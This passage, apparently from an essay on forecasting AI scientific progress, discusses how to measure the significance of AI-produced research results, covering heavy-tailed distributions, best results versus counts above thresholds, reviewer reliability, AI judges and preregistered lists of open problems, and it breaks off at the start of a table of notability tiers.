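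Shockley's argument gives some reason to prefer the multiplicative rule, but only while each factor can keep improving. Several of the eight factors have obvious limits. Once a researcher recognises every worthwhile result, for example, further gains have to come from the other factors.

Randomness in experiments also limits how well anyone can predict their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict experiments' scores before seeing the results, since a researcher who can do this doesn't need to run them. They repeated some experiments with different random starting values and estimated from the variation in scores that even a perfect predictor's error would be at least a third of the error from guessing that each score would equal the previous one. They extrapolated that models would close 90% of the gap between that guess and the best possible prediction by October 2030. The estimated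 limit applies to only one component of taste, but it supports the decision to build limits into the AI Futures Model.

The problem is much smaller for the original forecast of when AI will match the best human researcher, because that point is still on the human curve. The original forecasts of what happens afterwards depend on the part of the curve that nobody can observe. For systems beyond the best humans, a multiple such as "20 times the output of the median researcher on the same budget" is safer than a number of standard deviations, because it doesn't depend on s.

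### One percentile for an uneven system

A single percentile also implies that a system is about equally good at the different parts of research, or at least that its strengths and weaknesses combine as they do in people. Suppose output is the product of two skills, choosing questions and designing studies. A system with a quarter of the median skill at choosing questions and four times the median skill at designing studies has median output, as does a researcher with median skill at both. But if a good scientist supplies the questions, the system becomes far more useful than that researcher, although its percentile when working alone has not changed.

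In at least one field, current models compare better with a leading researcher on research design than on choice of question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, had 19 models propose studies of American politics and asked graders to compare the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist. The graders preferred GPT-4's research designs only 9% of the time, but they usually preferred the designs of models released since January 2026. The graders mostly considered the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's.

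The newest models are arguably above the 99th percentile at design, but it is doubtful that they are well below it at choosing questions, because the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. If experts have no common standard for a skill, neither a researcher nor an AI system has a well-defined percentile in it. Judging other people's proposals is a separate skill with its own ranking. Anthropic found that its best model matched researchers' preferences between safety proposals 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers.

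The profile varies even within experimental work. The strongest human experts in TasteVal began by measuring how much their results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to check its results. But by one test, the humans were no more original than the AI. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify the official submissions, and it found no human or AI submission with a component absent from the existing literature.

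Tasks that AI does poorly, or that people keep for themselves, also limit how much its strengths can raise output. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT for their research. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Suppose these also took up half of a scientist's working time, and AI made them ten times faster. The scientist would finish the same work in 55% of the time, raising output by a factor of 1.8. Making reading and writing instantaneous would raise the factor only to 2. With s = 1, the 1.8-fold gain would move a median scientist to the 73rd percentile, even though the AI might read and write far faster than any human.

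A scientist working with AI therefore ranks at a different percentile from the AI alone. Even OpenAI's October release was partly joint work between people and AI, since people supplied the problems, the first of Shockley's eight factors.

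## Averages, records and counts when a few results matter most

Results differ in significance even more than researchers differ in output, so it is hard to compare AI contributions from year to year. Suppose AI systems produce 400 results in one year and 2,000 in the next. A forecaster could compare the average significance, the significance of the best result, or the number of results that reach a fixed level. Because significance has a heavy-tailed distribution, these three measures can give different answers even if the systems' ability has not changed. The choice of measure would hardly matter if significance varied as little as human height. The average requires an interval scale, while the other two measures require only a ranking.

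### Power-law tails

A power law can have an even heavier tail than the lognormal. Above some minimum level, the share of results with a significance of more than x is

share above x = (x / minimum)^(−a)

where a is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If a is 1.5, results above 20 are 2.8 times rarer than results above 10, and results above 100 are 32 times rarer. (Many papers quote an exponent that is higher by 1, because they describe the density of results at x instead of the share above it. The figures here are all tail exponents.)

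If a is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. Suppose a is 1 and 1,000 results have a significance between 1 and 2. Another 500 will be between 2 and 4, 250 between 4 and 8, and so on. Each group has half as many results as the one before, but those results are twice as significant, so every group adds the same amount to the total. Since there is no last group, the total has no limit. When a is above 1, each group adds less than the one before, and the mean is a/(a − 1) times the minimum, or three times the minimum if a is 1.5. The variance depends on squared values, so it is infinite unless a is above 2.

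Any real set of results has an average, even if the distribution it comes from has an infinite mean. Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that these averages differ enormously from one sample to the next, so one sample's average is a poor guide to another's.

Estimates of the exponent depend on what people measure. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) reports an exponent of about 2.2 for citations to papers published in 1981, among papers with at least 160 citations. Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, had no good data on the returns to research, so they used film revenues as a stand-in and got 1.3 to 1.5. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) gives about two thirds for the financial returns on new drugs, which would make the mean infinite. None of these quantities measures scientific significance,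 but the estimates suggest that a forecaster should at least consider exponents between 1 and 2.

### Averages that depend on one result

*The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012), which compares 500 universities by their publications, shows how much one paper can change an average. The University of Göttingen ranked second on average normalised citations, with a score of 2.04, where 1 is the world average. Without a single 2008 paper that had been cited more than 16,000 times by the end of 2010, Göttingen would have scored 1.09 and ranked 219th.

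Halving the typical error in the average takes four times as many results with ordinary data, and eight times as many with an exponent of 1.5. If the exponent is below 1, more data do not help, because the largest result grows as fast as the total.

One remedy is to average the logarithms of the significance scores. Suppose nine results score 1 and one scores 1,000. The ordinary average is about 101, and the average based on logarithms is about 2. Using logarithms prevents one result from dominating the comparison, but it hides most of the difference between a year with a historic breakthrough and a year without one.

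### Telling a power law from a lognormal

A lognormal always has a finite mean and variance, but a power law may not, so it helps to know which distribution applies. The estimate of a power law's exponent is the number of results above the minimum divided by the sum of ln(result / minimum) over those results. Its standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of results. With 25 results and an estimate of 1.5, the standard error is 0.3 and the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 2.1. An exponent of 0.9 implies an infinite mean, while an exponent of 2.1 implies a finite mean and variance.

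This calculation also assumes that the data follow a power law, which is hard to check. People often check by plotting the data on logarithmic axes and looking for a straight line. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight. A formal test could not rule out a power law for any of the three samples. Even with citation data for 415,229 papers, they found that a lognormal fitted about as well as a power law.

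Lognormal and power-law distributions differ most among the largest results. In *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs*, Rodríguez Navarro and Brito (2018) drew simulated citation counts for 150,000 papers from a lognormal and fitted a power law to the upper tail. Among the 1,500 most cited papers, only the top 20 or so clearly departed from the fitted power law.

Those few papers matter a great deal to a forecast of breakthroughs. If a lognormal with s = 1.5 and a power law with exponent 2 have the same threshold for the top 0.1%, their thresholds for the top 1% are also nearly the same. But a one-in-a-million result is 12 times the top-0.1% threshold under the lognormal and 32 times under the power law.

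### Records and the number of attempts

The best result of the year attracts the most attention, and it tends to improve as people make more attempts. Among n results, one expects about one result so significant that only a share of 1/n would exceed it. For a power law, setting (x / minimum)^(−a) equal to 1/n gives

best result ≈ minimum × n^(1/a)

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves a general version of this rule that also covers other distributions. The table shows how much the best result typically improves with more attempts at the same level of ability.

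| Distribution of significance | 10 times the attempts | 100 times the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 2/3 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | 4.6-fold | 22-fold |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| Lognormal, s = 1, starting from 100 attempts | 2.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

By comparison, the tallest of 1,000 men is usually only about 5 cm taller than the tallest of 100.

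Even a scale that only ranks results has this problem. Suppose a company makes ten times as many attempts this year as last year, with the same model and equally hard problems. Ten of every eleven attempts over the two years are from this year, so this year's best result has a 10 in 11 (91%) chance of beating last year's, even without any progress. With the same number of attempts each year, the chance would be 50%.

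Records also vary widely from year to year. At an exponent of 1.5, the best result in a one-in-ten lucky year is about eight times as significant as the best in a one-in-ten unlucky year. At the same exponent, the best result is at least three times as significant as the second best about 19% of the time.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts at their 68 Erdős problems, and it solved more of them. The model solved two in the controlled run, which cost roughly $20,000, and five across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000. Erdős posed one of the other three in 1931, and it was probably the oldest of his problems still open. The number of solutions rose much less than the spending, partly because most of the money went on repeated attempts at problems the model never solved.

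This makes headline discoveries hard to interpret while companies are buying more computing power and more people are using the models. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown said in a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he did not say how many. In October the company posed about 4,000 problems. If it had tried 100 in August, we would expect the increase alone to make the best result about 12 times as significant at an exponent of 1.5, or about three times as significant for a lognormal with s = 1. The October model may well have been better too, but we can't tell by how much from the best results.

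### Counts above a threshold

A count of results above a fixed level is much less sensitive to outliers, because a historic result adds 1, the same as a result just above the threshold. Göttingen ranked 238th by the share of its papers among the most cited 10% in their fields, close to its rank by average citations when the famous paper is excluded. *The Leiden Ranking* treats this share as its most important measure of impact because outliers affect it much less.

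Counts still rise with the number of attempts, but the success rate, which is successes divided by attempts, does not. Its main weakness is that it is noisy when successes are rare. For example, GPT-6 Astra's two successes in 68 attempts gave the 95% interval of about 0.4% to 10% mentioned earlier. A model with a true rate at the lower end would get two or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate at the upper end would get two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The other four models solved none, but by the same method their true rates could be as high as 5%.

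The interval is a range for how well the model would do on other problems of the same kind. Its results would probably vary less in a rerun on the same problems, since GPT-6 Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. The interval is also calculated as if the problems were unrelated. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that one new insight could conceivably solve all seven. If so, the interval is too narrow.

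A low threshold gives larger and more precise counts, but of less important results. At an exponent of 1.5, raising the threshold tenfold leaves one result in 32. If the number of attempts stays the same, a forecaster needs about 15 results in the first year to distinguish a doubling in the second from chance. A sensible main threshold is therefore the highest one that about 15 results a year are likely to pass.

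Using several thresholds avoids having to rely on one compromise. Leech and colleagues report three figures for OpenAI's October release that can serve this purpose:

| Level | Results | Share of about 4,000 problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any result OpenAI counted | 372 | 9.3% | 8.4% to 10.2% |
| On a list of the "top 500" open problems, as ranked by AI | 90 | 2.3% | 1.8% to 2.8% |
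| "Fields Medal level" | 3 | 0.08% | 0.02% to 0.22% |

If another release of the same size contained six results at the top level instead of three, chance could easily explain the increase. A rise from 372 to 744 would almost certainly reflect a better model or easier problems.

For large groups of human papers, the exact threshold for counting top papers matters little. The Leiden team found that universities' shares of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of papers were almost perfectly correlated (0.99). Breakthroughs are too rare to count, so Rodríguez Navarro and Brito use this kind of regularity to estimate how often a university or country will produce them from how its more ordinary papers rank. The method assumes that breakthroughs and ordinary papers belong to one continuous distribution. This may not hold for AI systems, since a model could solve hundreds of minor problems and still be unable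 to solve a major one. Counting results at several levels of importance would reveal such a gap.

To measure change over time, the thresholds should be fixed levels of significance. A threshold such as "the top 10% of this year's papers", like normalised citations, doesn't show improvement in the field as a whole.

Counting results above several significance thresholds can't replace recording the number of attempts. If significance follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5, doubling the significance of every result raises the count above any high threshold 2.8-fold. Making 2.8 times as many attempts would raise all those counts by the same factor.

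### A simulated comparison

A simulation can show how the measures behave when the cause of a change is known. Suppose each attempt produces a result whose significance follows a power law with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.5, and any result above 10 counts as a success. For each result, a computer picks a random number r between 0 and 1 and calculates the significance as (1 − r)^(−1/1.5). An r of 0.5 gives a significance of 1.6, and an r of 0.999 gives 100.

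The first year has 1,000 attempts. The table compares it with two versions of the second year, one with ten times as many attempts and one in which every result is twice as significant. Each entry is a typical value calculated from the distribution, with, in brackets, the range that would cover the middle 80% of simulated runs.

| Measure | Year 1: 1,000 attempts | Year 2: 10,000 attempts, same ability | Year 2: 1,000 attempts, results twice as significant |
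|---|---|---|---|
| Mean significance | 2.9 (2.6–3.4) | 2.9 (2.8–3.2) | 5.7 (5.2–6.7) |
| Best result | 130 (57–450) | 590 (270–2,100) | 260 (110–900) |
| Number of successes | 32 (25–39) | 316 (294–339) | 89 (78–101) |
| Success rate | 3.2% (2.5–3.9%) | 3.2% (2.9–3.4%) | 8.9% (7.8–10.1%) |

The company raises its best result and its number of successes more by making more attempts than by improving its model. Only improving the model raises the success rate and the mean.

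The mean works well here because there are many results and the exponent is above 1. But in about 3% of runs, the first year would include a result of 1,000 or more, which alone would add at least 1 to the mean. With an exponent of two thirds, as for drug returns, making ten times as many attempts with the same ability would typically raise the mean about 3.2-fold but still leave the success rate unchanged.

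The simulation also assumes that the extra problems are as hard as the original ones. In practice, people may start with the problems they think a model can solve and move on to harder ones when they have more computing power. The success rate would then fall even though the model was no worse. A fixed set of problems avoids this, as long as enough of them remain unsolved.

### When the record is the right measure

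A reasonable objection is that society benefits mainly from the best results. Once doctors have an excellent treatment for a disease, the fifth-best treatment adds little. Jones builds this idea into a model of economic growth in which producers try many "recipes" for each product and use only the best. If recipes follow a power law with exponent 1.5 and the number tried grows by 30% a year, the best recipe improves by about 19% a year, even though nobody has become better at finding recipes.

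Growth in the number of attempts is one of the causes of impact, so a forecast of impact should predict it, not correct for it. But a single record is too narrow a measure of impact. A new theorem in geometry doesn't make an older one in number theory less useful, and Jones's model has a separate best recipe for each product. The best results in many areas would be a better guide to impact than the year's most famous result.

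Impact is also hard to judge over short periods. Sornette and Zajdenweber simulated a century of returns to research using a heavy-tailed distribution. In most years research cost slightly more than it returned, and a few lucky discoveries accounted for most of the growth.

A forecaster can still use success rates to estimate the chance of a major discovery. If each attempt has probability p of reaching some level, the chance that at least one of n attempts reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the October rate of three "Fields Medal level" results in 4,000, another 1,000 similar problems would have about a 53% chance of yielding at least one more. The ends of the 95% interval for that rate give chances of 14% and 89%, a wide range because the rate is based on only three results.

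## Asking experts to rate significance

To count the results above a threshold, someone has to decide which results reach it. Leech and colleagues described three of OpenAI's October results as "Fields Medal level", but another group of mathematicians might have said two or six, which would change the success rate. Experts can judge a result within weeks, long before its citations are informative, and they can consider what makes it important in its field. But their ratings are useful only if other experts would give similar ones.

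### How far reviewers agree

Most of the evidence on expert ratings comes from peer review. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and estimated the mean reliability of a single reviewer's rating at 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.40). This means that about a third of the variation in ratings reflects differences between manuscripts on which reviewers agree, and the rest comes from disagreement.

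Some of the studies reported kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The mean kappa was 0.17. If two reviewers would agree on half of all papers by chance, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 59%.

Even these figures may be too high. Larger studies found less agreement, and the mean reliability fell to 0.23 when Bornmann and colleagues gave those studies more weight. They concluded that studies reporting high agreement are less credible than those reporting low agreement.

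Reliability also depends on how much the papers differ in quality. If that variance were four times as large and reviewers disagreed as much as before, reliability would rise from 0.34 to 0.67. Experts who rate a mixture of routine notes and historic theorems will therefore look reliable, even if they can't tell two good papers apart.

In 2014 the programme chairs of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested how consistently whole committees judge papers by having two independent committees review the same 166 submissions. Both committees accepted the same 22 papers and rejected the same 101, but they disagreed on the other 43. The second committee rejected half of the 44 papers that the first accepted. Committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on about 64.

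NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and that rerunning the process would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The analysis also suggests that if the conference were more selective, its choices would be more arbitrary.

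This last finding matters for a scale whose top grade is rare. If two committees' scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, which roughly reproduces the 2014 result, the committees would share about half of their top 26% of papers, a quarter of their top 5%, and an eighth of their top 1%. Good papers greatly outnumber outstanding ones, so many papers at the very top of a committee's list are good papers that received lucky scores.

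Cortes and Lawrence (2021) re-examined the 2014 papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* and estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. They found no correlation between these scores and later citations among accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of this difference may be statistical, since accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which weakens any correlation, but a scale for breakthroughs has to distinguish between papers within that range.

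### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging several ratings of the same result cancels some of the disagreement. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, shows how much. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula follows from splitting the variation in ratings into two parts. With a reliability of 0.34, the part on which raters agree is 0.34 of the total and the part on which they differ is 0.66. Averaging the ratings of four independent raters leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by four, to 0.165, so the reliability of the average is 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.165), or 0.67.

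| Number of raters | Reliability if one rater has 0.34 | Reliability if one rater has 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Eight raters are enough for many purposes if the higher estimate is right. The lower estimate implies that reaching 0.80 takes about 14 raters.

The formula counts everything the raters agree on as true quality, though they may agree because they share a bias. Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.34 comes from a common preference for fashionable subjects. With eight raters, reliability is still 0.80, but only 57% of the variation in the averages reflects quality. With a thousand raters that share would be about 71%, and adding more would not raise it further. The ratings alone would not reveal the problem, because a shared bias makes raters agree more.

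### Discussion, confidence and clear cases

Raters can also discuss their disagreements. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field graded them from 1 to 5. Four researchers graded the proposals for each question, first alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades.

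Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Before any discussion, these matched 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, preferences that researchers reported holding with strong confidence matched 68% of the time.

The 68% agreement depended on combining discussion with strong confidence. Across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was only 49%, slightly lower than before discussion. When people were strongly confident but had not discussed their judgments, it was 59%. Discussion may help people find out which of their opinions they can defend, and the confidence question may then pick those out. The 68% is imprecise because it comes from only about 60 comparisons.

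The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Care and preparation can reduce both problems. In another 23%, they had different expectations about how well a technique would work. In 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. This would matter less on a scale of significance, since raters would judge only importance.

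Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had graded at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about both. They limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers agreed with the first one's choice 77% of the time, though the estimate could have been from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the limit removed. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had graded both proposals, agreement was 83%. One researcher supplied about 40% of the choices, and two supplied 71%, so the benchmark partly measures the taste of two people.

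Keeping only clear cases makes sense for testing AI models, because a pair that experts disagree on has no right answer. But the 92 pairs are about 1% of the 9,045 that 135 proposals can form, and the 77% figure for them is weak evidence about the rest. Among strongly confident choices between proposals written for different questions, agreement was 79% when the grades differed by at least two points. The published figures imply about 61% when the grades differed by exactly one point. A forecast question will often depend on a one-point difference, such as whether a result belongs in grade 3 or grade 4.

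The researchers also rarely gave the top grade of 5, which made up only 20 of their 1,071 grades. To measure how consistently experts recognise outstanding work, a panel would have to grade much more of it than its members normally see.

### What scientists prefer

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of scientists' opinions of AI-generated ideas. The researchers gave 26 AI models the background and central puzzle of each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, left out the preprint's own hypotheses, and asked for new ones. They then contacted the scientists who wrote the preprints. Of these, 6,749 rated ideas based on their own papers for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt them.

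Scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with a language model's similarity score, on which two texts with the same meaning score close to 1. An idea that scored 0.2 higher than another was typically rated about 0.7 points higher for probability and 0.6 points lower for novelty on a nine-point scale. Scientists were also about 0.26 points more willing to adopt it, even after allowing for differences in rated quality.

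This is only partly bias. The authors had usually tested their own hypotheses, so they had good reason to think a similar idea was true. Their extra willingness to adopt it is harder to defend. The same tendency would lead a panel rating AI discoveries to favour results that continue its members' own research. Averaging their ratings would not remove this bias if they all came from one school of thought.

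Highly cited scientists were less willing than their junior colleagues to adopt AI ideas, especially in the social sciences, but they rated the ideas' quality similarly. Willingness to adopt an idea also depended more than twice as much on its probability as on its novelty. Asking a panel "would you use this?" would therefore produce a different scale from asking "how much does this matter to your field?", and the first scale would depend more on who was on the panel.

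These findings may apply only partly to completed discoveries. The scientists were rating untested hypotheses, so they had to guess which were true, whereas a panel rating a verified theorem would not. Bao and colleagues also left out arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics, where many of the most important AI results have appeared.

### AI systems as judges

If eight experts each spent an hour on every one of OpenAI's 372 October results, they would need about 3,000 hours in total, so it is tempting to have AI systems rate the results instead.

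Bao and colleagues gave three AI systems the same instructions they had given the scientists. No system's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality they rated. The systems gave most ideas similar, fairly high marks, even when the prompt encouraged extreme scores. When they had to pick the more novel of two ideas, they did about as well as chance.

A correlation of 0.35 is better than it looks, because each scientist's rating also contains error. If the scientists were as unreliable as journal reviewers, two scientists' ratings of the same ideas would have a correlation of about 0.34. Even a judge who knew the experts' consensus exactly would then have a correlation of only 0.58, the square root of 0.34, with a single scientist's ratings.

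To measure how often human reviewers agree, Bao and colleagues used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one of two submissions, another reviewer agreed 61% of the time. Bao and colleagues then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings of AI ideas. The model correctly predicted which of two ideas a biologist would find more novel in 69% of cases, and which they would find more feasible in 62%. The two tasks differ too much for these figures to show that the model judges better than a human reviewer. A model trained this way also learns any biases its raters share.

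Newer models have not clearly improved on this. On TASTE's 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. All the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly. It was the only model that scored higher with longer reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when grading them one at a time. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

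The models often made the mistake of judging proposals by how well they answered their questions. Baig and colleagues had told both the researchers and the models to ignore this, because all the proposals answered their questions adequately. It mattered less on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, and there Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. If that figure and the 60% for all pairs come from the same test conditions, the model agreed with them on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Some models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places.

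A model with good judgement can still score low on a benchmark of this kind, because a model that judged research better than the ten researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them when they were wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this limit in TasteVal by scoring models on the results of experiments the models designed. They also had the same AI coding agent carry out every experiment, so that a model could not gain an advantage by programming well. No such test exists for the significance of a theorem, which depends on what other people later do with it.

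For now, AI judges are better suited to sorting large numbers of results than to deciding which deserve the top grade. They are also risky for rating results from similar models. Bao and colleagues warn that when the judge and the model that produced the result were trained on the same data, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions more than shared standards.

### Turning choices into an interval scale

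Asking experts which of two results matters more avoids some problems with grades. A strict judge may grade two results 2 and 3 while a generous one grades them 4 and 5, but both can still choose the same result as the more important. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to turn many such choices into a scale. He assumed that a judge's impression of each item varies around a typical value, so judges disagree more often about items that are closer together on the scale.

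The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry (1952) proposed a version that is easier to calculate, in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*. If results A and B have scale values a and b, then

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Item response theory uses the same curve, with a test question in place of the second result. Solving for the gap gives a − b = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of judges who prefer A.

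| Share who prefer A | Gap between A and B | 95% interval from 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.39 to 0.39 |
| 61% | 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.85 |
| 77% | 1.21 | 0.75 to 1.67 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.9 to 6.3 |

The gaps add up, so if 77% of judges prefer A to B and 77% prefer B to C, then A is 2.42 units above C, and the formula predicts that 92% will prefer A to C. Organisers can check this by asking judges to compare A and C directly. If only 70% chose A, a single scale would not fit the judges' opinions, perhaps because they judged usefulness in one comparison and depth in another.

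An agreement rate differs from a preference share. If 73% of reviewers prefer one paper to another, two random reviewers will both prefer the first 53% of the time and both prefer the second 7% of the time, so they agree about 61% of the time. If every pair of conference papers were equally hard to judge, the 61% agreement that Bao and colleagues found would correspond to a gap of about 1.0, not 0.45.

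Comparing very unequal results yields little information, as the last row of the table shows. If all 100 judges prefer the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a minor result, the formula gives an infinite gap, and organisers learn only that the gap is large. To measure it, they need a chain of intermediate results, each close enough to the next for judges to disagree. The 372 October results form 69,006 pairs, but judges don't need to compare them all. Comparing each result with ten others would take 1,860 choices per judge, or fewer if the judges divided up the pairs.

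Distances on this scale depend on how consistently the judges choose. If careful judges prefer result A to result B 90% of the time and hurried judges do so 77% of the time, the gap between the same two results is 2.20 log-odds units for the first group and 1.21 for the second. Scales from different panels or fields are therefore comparable only if the panels have rated some of the same items.

A gap on the scale also doesn't show how many times more significant one result is than another. Judges might prefer result A to result B by 77% to 23% because A is slightly more important, or because A is ten times more important but hard to understand. Differences on the scale show how clearly experts prefer one result to another. A forecaster who wants the total significance of a year's discoveries, including the few that are far more significant than the rest, would need a further judgement, such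 as how many results like B are worth one like A.

### Comparing discoveries from different decades

In *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen used paired comparisons to ask whether science has become more productive. They asked 93 physicists from leading departments to choose between discoveries that won the Nobel Prize in Physics, such as the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. The physicists judged 1,370 pairs, about 15 each. A decade's score was the chance that one of its discoveries beat a discovery from another decade.

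Physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s highest. Chemists and medical researchers rated later discoveries slightly higher than earlier ones. The number of scientists and spending on science had grown enormously over the century, so Collison and Nielsen concluded that science had become much less efficient.

The method is well suited to measuring change because the same people judge every decade at the same time, so nobody has to keep a standard steady for a hundred years. A panel could compare AI results from 2026 with human results from the 1990s in the same way.

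But the judges know older discoveries better. Physicists learn about the neutron as students and use it throughout their careers, while the consequences of a recent discovery may still be unclear. All the judges share this bias, so adding more of them would not remove it. The survey stopped at the 1980s because very few later discoveries had won a prize yet, which shows how long recognition can take even for the best work.

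Choosing Nobel prizes as the sample also limits the conclusion. Each field has at most one prize a year, so the survey compares typical prizewinning discoveries and can't show whether discoveries of that standard have become more common. The prizes also usually exclude work in newer subjects such as computer science. The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different objection to claims of this kind in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), arguing that we should expect steady progress from exponentially growing effort by default. He accepts that progress has been steady and disputes only whether this is a sign of decline.

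### A rating procedure

An organisation that wanted to rate AI results every year could start by describing each grade and giving examples. TASTE, for example, defined a 1 as a typical idea from a language model and a 5 as an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The definition of a 1 will not stay fixed, because a typical idea from a model in 2028 may be much better than one from 2026. Completed human results, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Feng and colleagues used, make steadier examples. The organisation should also tell judges in the descriptions to ignore difficulty and the amount of human help.

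The judges should not know whether a human or an AI produced each result. When Hall and Myers compared AI proposals with James Snyder's papers, they chose graders who were not very familiar with Snyder's work. They also suggest that people may value a research question partly because a human asked it, in which case knowing the author would change the rating. Blinding is impossible for a result as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. For less famous results, organisers could estimate the bias by telling half of the judges who the author was and comparing the two sets of grades.

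At least eight judges should grade each result that might reach the upper grades. One or two could screen the rest, since the NeurIPS evidence suggests reviewers recognise weak work fairly well. Judges should grade alone first, then discuss their disagreements and state how confident they are. The organisers should publish the uncertain grades along with the confident ones, so readers can see how many results lie near a boundary. Paired comparisons are most useful at the top, where several results may share a grade.

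Each year's set should also include some older results that earlier panels have already graded, without telling the judges which ones they are. Suppose eight judges grade ten of these reference items each year, and the average falls from 3.4 to 3.0. If individual grades have a typical error of 0.8, the change has a standard error of about 0.13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The judges have probably become stricter, and the organisers can add 0.4 to that year's other grades. Without the reference items, the same drift would look like a decline in the quality of AI discoveries. In a paired comparison, the reference items also put different years on the same scale.

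Finally, a new panel should grade the same results again after five and ten years. A forecast question can still resolve on the first grade, but the later grades show how far to trust it. If 20 results receive the top grade in 2026 and only 12 keep it in 2031, a forecaster should expect about 18 of the next 30 top-grade results to keep theirs for five years. The new panel should also grade a random sample of the results that first received low grades. Otherwise it could only lower the number of top-grade results, and would miss discoveries whose importance took years to become clear.

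## Grading open problems before they are solved

Experts who grade a finished result know how it turned out and often know who produced it. They can avoid this by grading the problem while it is still open. If mathematicians agree in January that settling a conjecture would be a major advance, then a proof in August counts as one, however easy it looks afterwards. The list of graded problems also includes those that nobody has solved, so it supplies part of the denominator for a success rate, which most announcements lack.

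Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, the list that contained the M23 and Hadamard problems, works this way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the January 2026 announcement of a 14-problem pilot, described the list as "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems. Scientists preregister a study by recording their hypotheses before they see the data, so they can't adjust the hypotheses to fit the data.

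### Four tiers and a checking program

The mathematicians who contributed the pilot problems also estimated how many people had seriously tried each one (from 2–4 to 50–100) and how long the best-placed expert would need for a 50% chance of solving it (from one week to ten years). They generally warned that their time estimates might be no better than noise.

On 31 July Epoch AI expanded the list to 50 problems. An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, now reviews submissions for significance. Epoch AI defines the four notability tiers as follows:

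| Tier | Definition |
|---|---|
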